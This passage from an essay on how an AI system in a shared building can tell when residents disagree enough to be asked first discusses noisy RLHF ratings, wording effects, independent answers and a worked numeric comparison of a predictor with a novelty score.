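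*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found similar problems in two collections of ratings of AI prompts and replies. In one, an annotator saw the same exchange of greetings three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In the other, people rated how harmful prompts were, and the same person's ratings of two prompts that the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 percent of cases. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and some annotators may have seen a real difference between the prompts in a pair. Inattention could also explain some of the inconsistency, although the researchers say that people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

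Removing the less consistent annotators also changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of the prompts. Those annotators had rated harm about 13 points lower than the others did. A developer who filters out inconsistent people may therefore also remove one side of a real disagreement.

If opinions depend on wording, so does contestedness. Suppose 80 percent of the tenants would accept "a camera to stop the lunch thefts" but only 30 percent would accept "a camera that films people eating". The disagreement probability is 0.32 for the first wording and 0.42 for the second, and the majority goes from accepting the camera to rejecting it. The question is still whether to install the camera, so this is not a construct shift.

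Wording can also mislead a model that learns from pairs of labels. Suppose half of the training pairs come from each kind of wording, and the model isn't given the wording. The average acceptance rate is 55 percent, which would imply that two labels differ 49.5 percent of the time, but the labels in a pair differ only 37 percent of the time. The model would treat this gap as missing knowledge about the options, although the only missing information is the wording that people read.

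Pair prediction also requires people to answer independently. If the second tenant has heard the first one's opinion and has none of his own, he may repeat it. The model would then underestimate how much people disagree and overestimate how much of its uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

Some new options don't have this problem. People form an opinion about a burst pipe immediately, and the researchers accept that people have stable preferences when one AI reply is clearly better than another. But when people haven't formed an opinion, a different wording could change their first answers, even if a system can predict those answers perfectly. Asking is still better than acting without consent, but the system should describe the option in more than one way and give people time to think before it counts their answers.

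### Asking whenever either signal is high

A practical response to these problems is to combine the two signals, using the predictor for familiar options and the novelty score for new ones. To illustrate what this can gain with invented numbers, suppose a system encounters 900 familiar options, 180 of them contested, and 100 new options, 50 of them contested.

A perfect novelty score flags all 100 new options and nothing else, so it catches 50 of the 230 contested options and raises 50 false alarms. Suppose the predictor catches 80 percent of the contested familiar options and wrongly flags 10 percent of the agreed ones. It has no useful information about new options and flags 30 percent of them, whether or not they are contested. It catches 159 contested options (144 familiar and 15 new) and raises 87 false alarms (72 familiar and 15 new).

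If the system asks when either signal is high, it catches 194 contested options (144 + 50) and raises 122 false alarms (72 + 50). It asks 70 more questions than the predictor alone would, and half of them concern contested options. The extra questions are worthwhile if missing a contested option is worse than asking one unnecessary question.

The result depends heavily on how many new options are contested. If only 5 of the 100 were contested, flagging the rest of the new options would catch 3.5 more contested ones on average, but also raise 66.5 more false alarms. In a building where most new events resemble the burst pipe, the system would do better to rely on the predictor and accept a few misses, unless a miss was about 19 times as bad as an unnecessary question.

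Real novelty scores also make mistakes. Suppose the score detects 70 percent of new options and wrongly flags 10 percent of familiar ones, independently of the predictor. The last row of the table assumes instead that the score detects 90 percent of the agreed new options but only 40 percent of the contested ones. This could happen if burst pipes produce strange sensor readings while requests for cameras look like requests for kettles.

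| Rule | Contested options caught (of 230) | False alarms | Total questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect novelty score alone | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Predictor alone | 159 | 87 | 246 |
| Either signal, perfect novelty score | 194 | 122 | 316 |
| Either signal, imperfect novelty score | 187 | 176 | 363 |
| Either signal, score that mostly misses contested new options | 177 | 183 | 360 |

Adding the imperfect novelty score to the predictor catches 28 more contested options but raises 89 more false alarms, about three for each catch. Most of the false alarms come from familiar options, which outnumber new ones nine to one. In the last row, the novelty score adds only 18 catches but 96 false alarms, so a developer might benefit more from lowering the predictor's own threshold. Choosing between these approaches requires a sample of new options that people have judged, because records of familiar options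 can't show how often either signal misses a contested new one.

The system can collect that sample by asking several tenants about the first camera separately, in the same words, and before they have discussed it. This gives it the independent labels that pair prediction requires. It should store the question's wording with the answers, and ask some of the tenants again later to see whether their opinions have changed. When someone proposes a camera for the bicycle shed, the predictor will then have at least one relevant case to learn from.
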